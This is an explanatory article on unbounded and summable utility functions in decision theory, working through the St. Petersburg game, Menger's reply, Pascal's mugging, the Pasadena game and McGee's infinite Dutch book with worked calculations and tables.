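# Unbounded but summable utility functions, and whether they escape the St. Petersburg and Pascal's mugging paradoxes

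## Why does utility without an upper limit cause trouble?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities the act might lead to, each weighted by its probability. Some utility functions have no upper limit, so for any number, however large, some outcome has a higher utility. Someone who thinks that saving two million lives is exactly twice as good as saving one million, and so on for larger numbers, has a utility function of this kind. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians, and later economists and philosophers, have found that such an agent makes strange choices when offered enormous prizes at tiny probabilities. The usual remedy is to set an upper limit on utility.

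### Expected utility

In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738; English translation 1954), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats. The average payment is 10,000 ducats, yet Bernoulli thought that the man could sensibly sell the ticket for 9,000 and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price.

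Expected utility accounts for both. Suppose the poor man assigns a utility of 0 to gaining nothing, 60 to gaining 9,000 ducats and 100 to gaining 20,000. Keeping the ticket has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50. Selling it gives him 60 for certain, so he sells. Both sums are small relative to the rich man's wealth, so his utility rises almost in proportion to the money. On his scale, gaining 9,000 ducats has a utility of 45, less than the ticket's 50, so he prefers the ticket.

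The unit and zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary. If we multiply each of the poor man's utilities by 3 and add 7, they become 7, 187 and 307. The ticket now has an expected utility of 157, against 187 for the sale, so he still sells. The ratio of the differences also stays the same, because the gain in utility from 9,000 ducats is still 60 per cent of the gain from 20,000. This ratio means that he would be indifferent between 9,000 ducats for sure and a 60 per cent chance of 20,000, whereas a utility of 60 has no meaning by itself. Whether the scale has a ceiling is also a fact about the agent's preferences, because changing the unit or zero point cannot create or remove one.

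A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two finite numbers, and unbounded otherwise. An unbounded function can have only finite values, though people often take "unbounded" to mean "infinite". A comment under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025), a forum post defending bounded utility, gives the example of counting the paper clips in the universe. The count has no upper limit, but it is finite in any particular universe.

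Pascal's wager requires infinite utility. Blaise Pascal argued that one should believe in God because heaven is infinitely good, and any positive probability of an infinite good outweighs every finite loss. A well-known weakness of the argument is that, for any act, including disbelief, one can imagine a god who rewards it infinitely. If each of these gods has some positive probability, every act has the same infinite expected utility, and the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

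An infinite value also breaks the ratios that give utility its meaning. The newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* compares a cheque for $1, a cheque for $2 and a prize of infinite utility. No gamble between the $1 and the infinite prize is exactly as good as the $2. The gamble is better if it gives any positive chance of the prize, and worse if it gives none. The encyclopedia concludes that utility must be bounded, but the example doesn't show this, because utility can be unbounded even when every outcome has a finite value. The paper-clip scale is like this, and for any three outcomes on it, some probability makes a gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one. The trouble with unbounded utility starts with gambles that have infinitely many possible prizes, each of finite value.

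### The St. Petersburg game

Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus described such a gamble in a 1713 letter, and the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728. In its modern form, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the player receives 2ⁿ dollars. The paradox is named after the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which published Daniel's paper.

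The expected prize is the sum of all the prizes, each multiplied by its probability. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for an agent whose utility is the logarithm (base 10) of the prize, which was Bernoulli's remedy.

| Flips | Probability | Prize | Contribution to expected prize | Contribution to expected log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 | 0.151 |
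| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $1 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | $1 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 | 0.003 |

Each row adds a dollar to the expected prize, and there are infinitely many rows, so the expected prize is infinite. An agent that values money in proportion to its quantity should therefore pay any finite price to play, even though it has a three in four chance of winning $4 or less. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even $25.

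Cutting the game short shows where the infinity comes from. If the casino ends the game after 10 flips, it is worth $10. If the casino ends it after 40, it is worth $40, although the top prize is then about $1.1 trillion. The full game is at least as good as every shortened version, and their values grow without limit, so it is worth more than any finite sum. But the player always wins a finite sum, so the game is worth more than anything it can pay. An agent that wins a trillion dollars should therefore, by its own standards, have preferred to keep the unplayed game.

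### Bernoulli's logarithm and Menger's reply

Bernoulli answered that a ducat means less to a man the more ducats he has. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to existing wealth, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. For a player who starts with nothing, a prize of 2ⁿ dollars then has utility n × log 2. The expected utility of the game is log 2 times the sum of n/2ⁿ (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 and so on). That sum is 2, so the expected utility is 2 × log 2 = log 4, or about 0.602, which is the utility of four dollars, and the game is therefore worth four dollars to the player.

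Bernoulli's own prizes began at one ducat instead of two, so he calculated that a player with no money should value the game at two ducats. A player who already had 10 ducats should value it at about three, one with 100 at about four and one with 1,000 at about six.

Cramer had reached a similar idea ten years earlier, in a letter that gives two versions of it. In one, he supposed that any sum above 2²⁴ ducats, about 17 million, gives no more pleasure than 2²⁴ ducats. The game is then worth 13 ducats, with half a ducat coming from each of the first 24 flips and one ducat from all later flips combined. In the other, satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, and the game is worth about 2.9 ducats. Only the version with the cap uses a bounded utility function, because the square root and the logarithm both grow without limit, though more and more slowly.

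In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that having utility grow more slowly than money is not enough, because the casino can raise the prizes to match. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* works this out for logarithmic utility. Suppose the prizes are $10², $10⁴, $10⁸, $10¹⁶ and so on, where the nth exponent is 2ⁿ. Their base-10 logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16, and the probabilities are still 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16. Each prize therefore contributes exactly 1 to the expected utility, which is again infinite.

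The same problem arises for any utility function without an upper limit, not just the logarithm. *Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters 2011) quotes a 1951 passage in which the economist Kenneth Arrow gives the general construction. If utility rises without limit as money increases, then for every n there is some sum of money xₙ with a utility of 2ⁿ. A game that pays xₙ when the first head comes on flip n has the same payoffs in utility as the original game has in dollars, so its expected utility is infinite. The construction fails only if utility has an upper limit. If no outcome has a utility above some number M, no average of utilities can exceed M, so every gamble has a finite value.

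Peters thinks Menger was wrong to leave out the price of the ticket. An agent with logarithmic utility assigns minus infinity to having nothing, so it will refuse any price that might leave it with nothing, which limits what it will pay. This is correct, but it helps very little. Peters considers a version of the game whose smallest prize is about seven dollars, and by his figures the agent should pay anything short of its entire fortune to play. The objection also depends on the logarithm falling to minus infinity at zero. Under Cramer's square root function, having nothing has a finite utility, and with prizes of 4ⁿ dollars a player who stakes everything he owns still has infinite expected utility. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, also rejects the claim that Menger was wrong.

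Whether expected utility is finite depends on the probabilities as well as the prizes. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, arranges the proposed solutions around d'Alembert's ratio test, by which a sum of positive terms is finite if each term is eventually smaller than the one before by at least some fixed proportion. Each term here is a probability times a utility. If the probabilities halve at every step and the utilities double, the terms stay the same size and the sum is infinite. If the utilities grow by only half at every step, each term is three-quarters of the one before and the sum is finite. When probabilities fall faster, the sum can stay finite even if utilities grow faster.

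Doubting that the casino will pay avoids the infinite expected value only if the doubt is complete. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the game a liar, since no bank is large enough to cover it. But as Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson pointed out in 2012, if an agent gives the offer a one-in-a-billion chance of being genuine, all prizes included, it must multiply infinity by one billionth, and the product is still infinite.

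### Pascal's mugging

The St. Petersburg game needs an infinite list of prizes, but Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, described a case that needs only one threat. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

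Nobody would believe the stranger, but it is unclear whether one can assign his claim a probability low enough to offset the number of victims. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, had in mind a machine that judges hypotheses by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis is less probable the longer the shortest computer program that expresses it. A story about magic powers needs a long program, so it starts out very improbable. The number of victims, however, takes only a few symbols to write down, and each extra arrow adds almost nothing to the program's length while vastly increasing the stakes. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would give a number that is, for practical purposes, still 3↑↑↑↑3.

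The usual reply to Pascal's wager does not work either. That reply sets rival gods against each other, which is possible because infinite expectations are all the same size. In the mugging, the stakes are finite, so unless the probability that paying saves the victims exactly equals the probability that paying dooms them, the small difference between the two, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, determines the decision. Yudkowsky offered no solution, but he was more confident that he would not pay than he was in any theory that implied he should.

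Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with exact figures and replaced the threat with a promise. His Pascal measures utility in happy days, without an upper limit, so 2,000 days are twice as good as 1,000. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in a thousand. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal sensibly replies that he finds the larger promise much harder to believe.

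The mugger claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has such powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the exchange fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, less the one day in the wallet. Pascal can find no fault in the arithmetic. He worries about the paradoxes of infinity, but the mugger tells him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

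Pascal gave up his earlier defence when he named a single probability for every promise. The mugger could then choose how much to promise, much as Menger's casino fits its prizes to the coin's fixed odds. A later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, drops the magic. Its stakes come from plausible facts about the long-term future and the very small chance that an everyday act, here buying a stranger a pint, will affect it.

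### With a ceiling and without one

A bound on utility resolves all these cases. Suppose that n happy days have a utility of 100 × n/(n + 1,000), which keeps rising with n but never reaches 100. No St. Petersburg game can be worth more than 100 to an agent with this utility function. If the agent thinks the mugger has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, no promised number of happy days can add more than 10⁻¹⁴ to its expected utility. A single day is worth far more than that to an agent with an ordinary life ahead, so it keeps its wallet.

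The same formula shows the drawback of a bound. The first 1,000 days are worth 50, the next 1,000 about 17, and all later days together less than 34, whether there are a million of them or 3↑↑↑↑3. Any bounded scale that keeps rising must eventually flatten out like this, so the agent cares less and less about each further good. That may be tolerable for money or ice cream, but it is harder to accept for lives saved, since the millionth person presumably has as much to lose as the first. An agent with no bound can care fully about each life, but it seems that anyone could exploit it by naming a large enough number.

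Another comment under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* proposes a third option, which lets the utility function have no upper limit but requires it to be summable. This means that very large gains and losses must be improbable enough that the expected absolute value of utility is finite.

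## When is an unbounded utility function summable?

A utility function U is summable under a probability distribution P if the average size of its values, weighted by probability, is finite. When the possible outcomes form a list x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the condition is

P(x₁)|U(x₁)| + P(x₂)|U(x₂)| + P(x₃)|U(x₃)| + … < ∞.

The bars stand for absolute value, so a loss of 5 counts as 5. When outcomes vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum and the condition becomes ∫|U| dP < ∞. Both versions can be written as E|U| < ∞, where E stands for expectation. Most mathematicians say "integrable" instead of "summable". The condition also appears in decision theory, where Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, call a gamble that meets it "strongly integrable".

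A bounded utility function meets the condition whatever the probabilities are, because the average of |U| cannot exceed the bound. Whether an unbounded function meets it depends on the probabilities. Changing the unit or zero point of the scale makes no difference. For example, multiplying every utility by 3 and adding 7 gives an expected absolute utility of at most 3 × E|U| + 7, which is finite if E|U| is.

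### Counting planets

The comment under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* that proposes summable utility gives the example of an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to each planet in the universe. The agent believes that the universe has one planet with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and in general n planets with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Its utility function is unbounded because there could always be one more planet.

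We can find the expected utility by adding up the probabilities that each planet exists. The first certainly exists, so it contributes 1. A second exists with probability 1/2, a third with probability 1/4 and a fourth with probability 1/8. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2. Universes with ten or more planets have a combined probability of 1/512 and contribute 11/512 to the expected utility, about one per cent of the total.

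As in the St. Petersburg game, the result depends on how fast utility grows compared with how fast the probabilities fall. In the table, the agent's beliefs stay fixed while the value it places on n planets varies.

| Utility of n planets | Contribution of the universe with n planets | Expected utility | Share from universes with ten or more planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | n/2ⁿ | 2 | 1% |
| 1.9ⁿ | 0.95ⁿ | 19 | 63% |
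| 2ⁿ | 1 | infinite | not defined |

With 1.9ⁿ, each additional planet nearly doubles the utility, and most of the expected utility comes from universes that the agent considers very unlikely. The sum is still finite because each term is 5 per cent smaller than the one before. With 2ⁿ, the terms don't shrink, and the agent's beliefs about the universe amount to a St. Petersburg game.

Changing an agent's beliefs, like changing its utilities, can make its expected utility infinite. Suppose that an agent values each planet at 1, as in the original example, but thinks that the chance of at least n planets is 1/n. (The chance of exactly n is then 1/n − 1/(n + 1).) The nth planet adds 1/n to the expected utility, so the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit, though slowly.

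Calling a utility function "summable" without naming a distribution is therefore shorthand. An agent that chooses between acts also needs more than one distribution, since each act changes how likely the outcomes are. If pressing a button would create a universe in which the chance of at least n planets is 1/n, an agent that counts planets has a summable utility function only if it doesn't consider the button. The comment relies on the agent's beliefs to exclude such buttons, and gives the example of a casino that is very unlikely to have many planets to hand out. Another commenter objects that this takes a very strange prior (the agent's probabilities before it sees any evidence).

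### How thin the tails must be

The probabilities of very large gains and losses are called the tails of a distribution. Markov's inequality gives a simple limit on them. For any positive number t,

P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ E|U|/t.

This is because outcomes whose utility is at least t in absolute value contribute at least t times their combined probability to E|U|, and that contribution cannot exceed E|U|. If E|U| is 2, as in the planet example, the agent can give a combined probability of at most two in a million to outcomes with a utility of a million or more. The actual probability is usually far lower than the upper bound. For ten or more planets, the upper bound is 1/5 and the agent's probability is 1/512.

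A distribution can satisfy a limit of this form and still fail the condition. When the chance of at least n planets is 1/n, multiplying the chance by n always gives 1, which is as steady as Markov's inequality requires, but the expected number of planets is infinite. An exact test adds up the tail probabilities themselves:

E|U| = ∫ P(|U| > t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

This is the continuous version of the planet-by-planet calculation. Utility is summable exactly when the integral is finite, so the chance that utility exceeds t must fall somewhat faster than 1/t.

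Another exact test uses the tail expectation, which is the part of E|U| that comes from outcomes larger than t in size. If E|U| is finite, the tail expectation shrinks to zero as t grows, just as the remainder of a convergent series does. Conversely, if the tail expectation is finite for even one value of t, E|U| is finite, because the remaining outcomes contribute at most t. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, treats this shrinking tail as the characteristic feature of unbounded functions with a finite integral. For any ε > 0, one can cut the function off at some height so that the part above the cut contributes less than ε, and likewise for losses. A normal distribution (the bell curve) over utility passes this test. With mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it allows arbitrarily large utilities, yet E|U| is only about 0.8.

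Power laws are the borderline case. Suppose that P(|U| ≥ t) = t⁻ᵃ for every t from 1 upwards, where a is a positive constant. The exact test gives

E|U| = 1 + ∫ t⁻ᵃ dt, with t running from 1 to infinity.

The integral is 1/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. When the integral is finite, E|U| is a/(a − 1), and outcomes larger than t contribute a share t¹⁻ᵃ of it. The table shows how quickly this share grows as a approaches 1.

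| Exponent a | E\|U\| | Size above which outcomes contribute the last 1% | Probability of exceeding that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1.1 | 11 | 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²² |
| 1 | infinite | none | none |

If an agent's chance of exceeding a utility of t falls like a power law with an exponent of 1.1, its expected utility is finite and modest. But to calculate it to within one per cent, the agent must consider outcomes with probabilities near one in 10²². Summability guarantees that the tail's contribution eventually becomes negligible, but not that this happens soon. The agent that values n planets at 1.9ⁿ is in a similar position, since its tail roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.08.

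If utility grows more slowly than wealth, expected utility can be finite even when expected wealth is infinite. Suppose an agent's possible wealth follows a power law with a tail exponent of 0.8. Its expected wealth is infinite because the exponent is below 1. With Cramér's square root function, a utility of t requires t² in money, so the exponent for utility is twice as large, 1.6, and expected utility is finite. Menger's casino makes expected utility infinite again by choosing prizes large enough to bring that exponent back down to 1.

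### Why the definition uses absolute values

Gains and losses can cancel, so a sum that keeps the signs can have a finite total even when the gains alone and the losses alone are infinite. The forum post *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* gives an example in which outcome n has probability 2⁻ⁿ and utility (−2)ⁿ/n. The utilities are −2, 2, −8/3, 4, −32/5 and so on. Multiplied by their probabilities, they give

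−1 + 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 + … = −ln 2, or about −0.69.

The gamble looks slightly bad. But we can also add the same terms in a different order, taking one loss and then four gains each time. The first round is −1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8, the second is −1/3 + 1/10 + 1/12 + 1/14 + 1/16, and so on. The running total is 0.042 after five terms, 0.026 after ten and 0.018 after fifteen, and it converges to 0. The gamble now looks neutral, even though every term of the first sum appears exactly once in the second.

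Adding the terms in a different order can give a different total. To reach 100, one adds gains until the total passes 100, subtracts one loss, adds gains until it passes 100 again, and so on. Enough gains always remain because the gains alone add up to infinity, and the overshoot shrinks to zero because the terms do. The newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article names the general result, Riemann's rearrangement theorem. A series is called conditionally convergent if it has a finite total but its absolute values do not, and the terms of any such series can be reordered to give any total, including plus or minus infinity.

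Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, argued that the order in which the outcomes could occur does not settle which sum is correct. Their "Pasadena game" uses the same numbers with the signs reversed and lets a coin choose the outcome, as in the St. Petersburg game. They imagined writing each possible payoff on a card, dropping the cards and restacking them in a different order. The payoffs and their probabilities are unchanged, so the game is no better or worse, but adding the probability-weighted payoffs from top to bottom may now give a different value. Such a game has no expected utility, so an agent that maximizes expected utility has no way to decide whether to play.

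If E|U| is finite, the order in which outcomes are added does not affect the total. For any ε > 0, some finite set of outcomes accounts for all of E|U| except an amount less than ε. Every order eventually includes that whole set, and from then on its running total stays within ε of the set's total. The totals from any two orders therefore differ by at most 2ε, and since this holds for every ε > 0, they are equal.

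The St. Petersburg game also fails the condition, but because it has no losses, its terms add up to infinity in every order. A weaker condition that allowed expected utilities of plus or minus infinity would exclude only gambles like the Pasadena game, and would leave the agent with no way to choose among infinitely good options, as with the rival gods in Pascal's wager. Requiring E|U| to be finite excludes both kinds of gamble.

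The condition also limits how much an unlikely event can matter. If an event A has probability δ, then for any number t, the outcomes in A whose utility is at most t in absolute value contribute at most t × δ, and the other outcomes in A contribute at most the tail expectation. Both contributions can be made as small as we like by choosing t large enough and then δ small enough. For a given summable utility function, every sufficiently improbable event therefore makes a negligible difference to expected utility. This fails in the Pasadena game. Sprenger and Heesen point out that the game can become extremely good, extremely bad or something in between, depending on which very improbable outcomes one ignores.

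### Learning and mixing

An agent whose utility is summable today will receive evidence tomorrow, and some of it will favour large outcomes. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* proves that evidence cannot make the sum infinite, provided that the agent gave it a positive probability beforehand. Let Y be the evidence. The probability of an outcome x given Y is the probability that x and Y both occur, divided by P(Y). Since x and Y cannot both occur more often than x does, this is at most P(x)/P(Y). Multiplying by |U(x)| and adding up over all outcomes gives

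E[|U| given Y] ≤ E|U|/P(Y).

Suppose the agent in the planet example learns that the universe has at least ten planets. It had given this a probability of 1/512, so by the inequality its expected utility can now be at most 2 × 512 = 1,024. The actual figure is 11, because learning of nine planets beyond the first adds 9 to the original 2. Surprising evidence can greatly raise an agent's expected utility but cannot make it infinite.

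Some evidence has a prior probability of zero, such as the exact value of a continuous measurement or an endless series of observations. The post's author suspected that summability almost always survives updating on such evidence too, and asked readers for a proof. A standard fact about conditional expectations provides one. Before the evidence arrives, the average of E[|U| given the evidence] over everything the agent might observe equals E|U|, which is finite because U is summable. If the agent had a positive probability of observing something that made this conditional expectation infinite, the average would be infinite too. So the agent's utility will remain summable with probability 1.

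Mixing finitely many summable gambles also produces a summable gamble. If a coin that lands heads with probability p decides whether the agent receives gamble A or gamble B, the mixture's E|U| is p times that of A plus (1 − p) times that of B. This is finite if both parts are, and the same holds for any finite number of gambles, even if each has infinitely many outcomes. A commenter on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a forum post about conflicts between unbounded utility and simple principles of preference, observes that the probability distributions an agent with unbounded utility can accept may form a collection that is closed under finite mixing and under conditioning on events of positive probability.

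Countable mixtures, which draw on an infinite list of gambles, can break the condition. Suppose gamble n is a sure prize with a utility of 2ⁿ, so its E|U| is 2ⁿ, which is finite. If the mixture gives each gamble n a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, it is the St. Petersburg game, whose expected utility is infinite. Arrow's construction gives a similar list of prizes, or of losses, for any unbounded utility function. So if a collection of distributions includes every sure outcome and every countable mixture of its members, no unbounded utility function is summable on it.

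Many countable mixtures still have a finite E|U|. A mixture's E|U| is the probability-weighted average of its components' values, so if those are all below some number M, the mixture's is too. For example, a lottery over infinitely many versions of the planet example, each with an expected utility below 5, has an expected utility below 5. The mixture's E|U| is infinite only when its components' values have no upper bound and the probabilities of drawing the gambles with larger values do not fall fast enough.

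*Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (2012) uses a systematic way to choose which distributions to admit. It starts with a gauge function, which assigns every outcome a number of at least 1 and serves as a standard of growth. It then obtains unbounded utility functions by imposing integrability conditions on the distributions. If we admit only distributions under which the gauge has a finite expectation, every utility function that stays within some fixed multiple of the gauge is summable under all of them. With a gauge of 1.9ⁿ for n planets, the admissible distributions include the one in the planet example, and an agent may value n planets at n, n² or 50 × 1.9ⁿ. Finite mixtures of admissible distributions are also admissible. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, also started from a collection of distributions closed under finite mixing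 and gave axioms under which every member has a finite expected utility, without forcing utility to be bounded.

### An unbounded function for any beliefs

Some distributions have such thick tails that one might doubt whether any unbounded utility function could be summable under them. In fact one always exists. Suppose that an agent considers infinitely many outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … possible and gives them positive probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … that add up to 1. Let rₙ be the probability remaining from outcome n onwards, so that r₁ = 1, r₂ = 1 − p₁ and so on. Now set

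U(xₙ) = 1/√rₙ.

The remaining probability rₙ shrinks towards zero, so these utilities grow without limit. Their expected value is the sum of the terms pₙ/√rₙ. Since pₙ is the difference between rₙ and rₙ₊₁, we can factor it as a difference of two squares:

pₙ = (√rₙ − √rₙ₊₁)(√rₙ + √rₙ₊₁) ≤ 2√rₙ(√rₙ − √rₙ₊₁).

Dividing by √rₙ gives pₙ/√rₙ ≤ 2(√rₙ − √rₙ₊₁). When we sum the right-hand sides, every square root after the first cancels, which leaves at most 2√r₁ = 2. The expected utility is therefore at most 2, however slowly the probabilities fall.

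For the agent that assigns probability 1/n to at least n planets, the construction sets the utility of n planets at √n. The expected utility is about 1.86, although the expected number of planets is infinite. In the original planet example, the construction gives a utility function that grows by a factor of √2 with each planet, and the expected utility is about 1.71. The argument also works for continuous distributions if one divides the possible outcomes into infinitely many groups, each with positive probability, and gives every outcome in a group the same utility.

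So believing that infinitely many outcomes are possible does not by itself rule out unbounded, summable utility. The proof does not establish whether the agent would want the function it produces. It assigns utilities to outcomes by their positions on a list, so a different order would give a different function. In the discussion under *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility*, one commenter suggested that when utilities and probabilities conflict, the agent should change its utilities, since nature supplies the probabilities and the agent has some freedom over its utilities. Another replied that utility functions are not arbitrary, because they come from the agent's preferences. On that view, an agent that cares equally about every planet cannot switch to √n just to make a sum converge. Under √n it would value the first planet at 1 and the hundredth at about 0.05, so it would no longer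 have its original preferences.

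## Can a casino win for certain against an agent with unbounded utility?

The previous sections considered gambles one at a time, but a casino can also offer an agent many bets that each look attractive and together lose whatever happens. Such a set of bets is a Dutch book, and many philosophers think that an agent that would accept one is irrational. Vann McGee (1999), in *An airtight Dutch book*, argued that a casino with infinitely many bets can make a Dutch book against any agent that has unbounded utility and thinks that infinitely many states of the world are possible. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* treats his proof as a compelling reason to bound utility.

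### McGee's bets

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) give a version that needs only a fair coin. The casino will toss the coin until it lands tails. Before the first toss, it offers an endless list of bets, and the table shows the first four. The stakes are in units of utility, and a bet is void if neither of its conditions comes true.

| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected value |
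|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 9 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 21 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 45 if tails first comes on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

Bet 1 loses only if a fair coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. Bet 2 loses 4 with probability 1/2 and gains 9 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is −2 + 2.25 = 0.25. In every later bet the gain is half as likely as the loss but slightly more than twice as large, so all the bets are favourable.

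Suppose the agent takes all the bets and tails first comes up on toss 3. The agent gains 21 on bet 3 and loses 22 on bet 4, and every other bet is void, so it loses 1 overall. It also loses 1 if tails first comes up on any other toss, because each bet's loss is one more than the previous bet's gain. If tails never comes up, the agent loses 1 on the first bet. It therefore loses exactly 1 in every case, so the casino can collect without tossing the coin.

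No finite number of these bets has this effect. The first n bets together are worth

1.5 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ.

This total rises towards 2 as the agent takes more bets, but the complete set is worth −1. The difference of 3 comes from the last bet. An agent that stops after bet n loses 1 if tails comes before toss n, and gets nothing if tails comes after it. If tails comes exactly on toss n, the agent keeps a prize of 3(2ⁿ − 1), because it did not take the next bet, which would have cancelled the prize.

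| Bets taken | Chance of losing 1 | Prize | Chance of the prize | Prize's contribution | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 9 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 21 | 1/8 | 2.625 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 3,069 | 1 in 1,024 | 2.997 | 1.999 |
| 20 | 99.9998% | 3,145,725 | about 1 in a million | just under 3 | just under 2 |
| All | 100% | none | none | 0 | −1 |

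With each additional bet, the prize becomes half as likely and slightly more than twice as large, so it still contributes nearly 3 to expected utility. An agent that takes every bet has no last bet, so it never keeps a prize.

In a passage quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, McGee admitted that nobody has time to make infinitely many bets, but he thought it would be surprising if rationality worked only for agents with finitely many choices.

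### The envelope of a set of plans

McGee's bets pass the summability test if we apply it to one plan at a time, so an agent with summable utility is not automatically safe from them. The first n bets together have only three possible payoffs, and their expected absolute value is 4 − 5/2ⁿ, which is below 4 for every n. Taking all the bets loses 1 for certain, so the expected absolute value is 1. If the casino lets the agent stop after any bet but not skip one, every available plan is summable, and the agent still improves its prospects each time it takes another bet.

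What matters is how large the payoffs are across all the plans. For each state of the world, take the largest absolute payoff that any plan gives in that state. The result is the envelope of the plans. If tails first comes on toss n, the plan of stopping after bet n pays 3(2ⁿ − 1), shorter plans pay nothing and longer ones lose 1. The envelope is therefore 3(2ⁿ − 1) with probability 1/2ⁿ, and its expected value is

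1.5 + 2.25 + 2.625 + 2.8125 + …

The terms approach 3, so their sum is infinite and the envelope is a St. Petersburg gamble. No single plan pays out this gamble, because the agent would have to know in advance when tails will come. But the envelope is large enough that the expected values of the finite plans can approach 2 while their payoffs turn into a sure loss.

When the envelope has a finite expected value, favourable bets cannot add up to a sure loss. This follows from the dominated convergence theorem, a standard result about integrals. ("Dominated" means that no payoff exceeds the envelope.) The proof is short when the possible states can be listed. Let Sₙ be the agent's total payoff from the first n bets, S its total payoff from all of them, and G the envelope. Assume that E(G) is finite and that Sₙ approaches S in every state as n grows.

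Because E(G) is finite, for any ε > 0 some finite set of states accounts for all but less than ε of it. Sₙ approaches S in each of these states, and there are only finitely many of them, so for large enough n the gap between Sₙ and S contributes less than ε there. In all other states, neither Sₙ nor S exceeds G in absolute value, so the gap is at most 2G and contributes less than 2ε. So the expected values of Sₙ and S differ by less than 3ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, E(Sₙ) approaches E(S).

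If every bet has a positive expected value, E(Sₙ) increases with n, so E(S) is at least the expected value of the first bet, which is positive. But an agent that loses in every state has a negative E(S), so the bets cannot form a Dutch book.

McGee's bets satisfy the first assumption but violate the second. They satisfy the first because the agent wins or loses on only two of them in any state where tails comes up. A bound on utility is a stronger condition than the proof needs, but it stops McGee's casino because it keeps the envelope below a fixed number, which guarantees the second assumption.

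### A casino with limited wealth

McGee's casino must be able to pay prizes of any size. Suppose instead that its wealth follows the planet distribution from the previous section, so that with probability 2⁻ⁿ it owns n planets, each worth one unit of utility to the agent. The coin is independent of the casino's wealth. When the agent wins, the casino pays the full prize if it can, and otherwise hands over everything it has.

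Bet 1 promises three planets. The casino certainly has a first planet, has a second with probability 1/2 and has a third with probability 1/4, so it delivers 1.75 planets on average when the agent wins. The agent wins half the time, so the bet is worth 0.875 planets. The agent should take it.

In Bet 2, the casino promises nine planets, but it pays just under two on average because that is all it owns on average. The agent wins with probability 1/4, so its expected gain is about 0.5. It loses 4 with probability 1/2, an expected loss of 2, so it should refuse. Bet 3 is worse, with an expected loss of 2.5 and an expected gain below 0.25. The agent therefore takes only one bet and comes out ahead.

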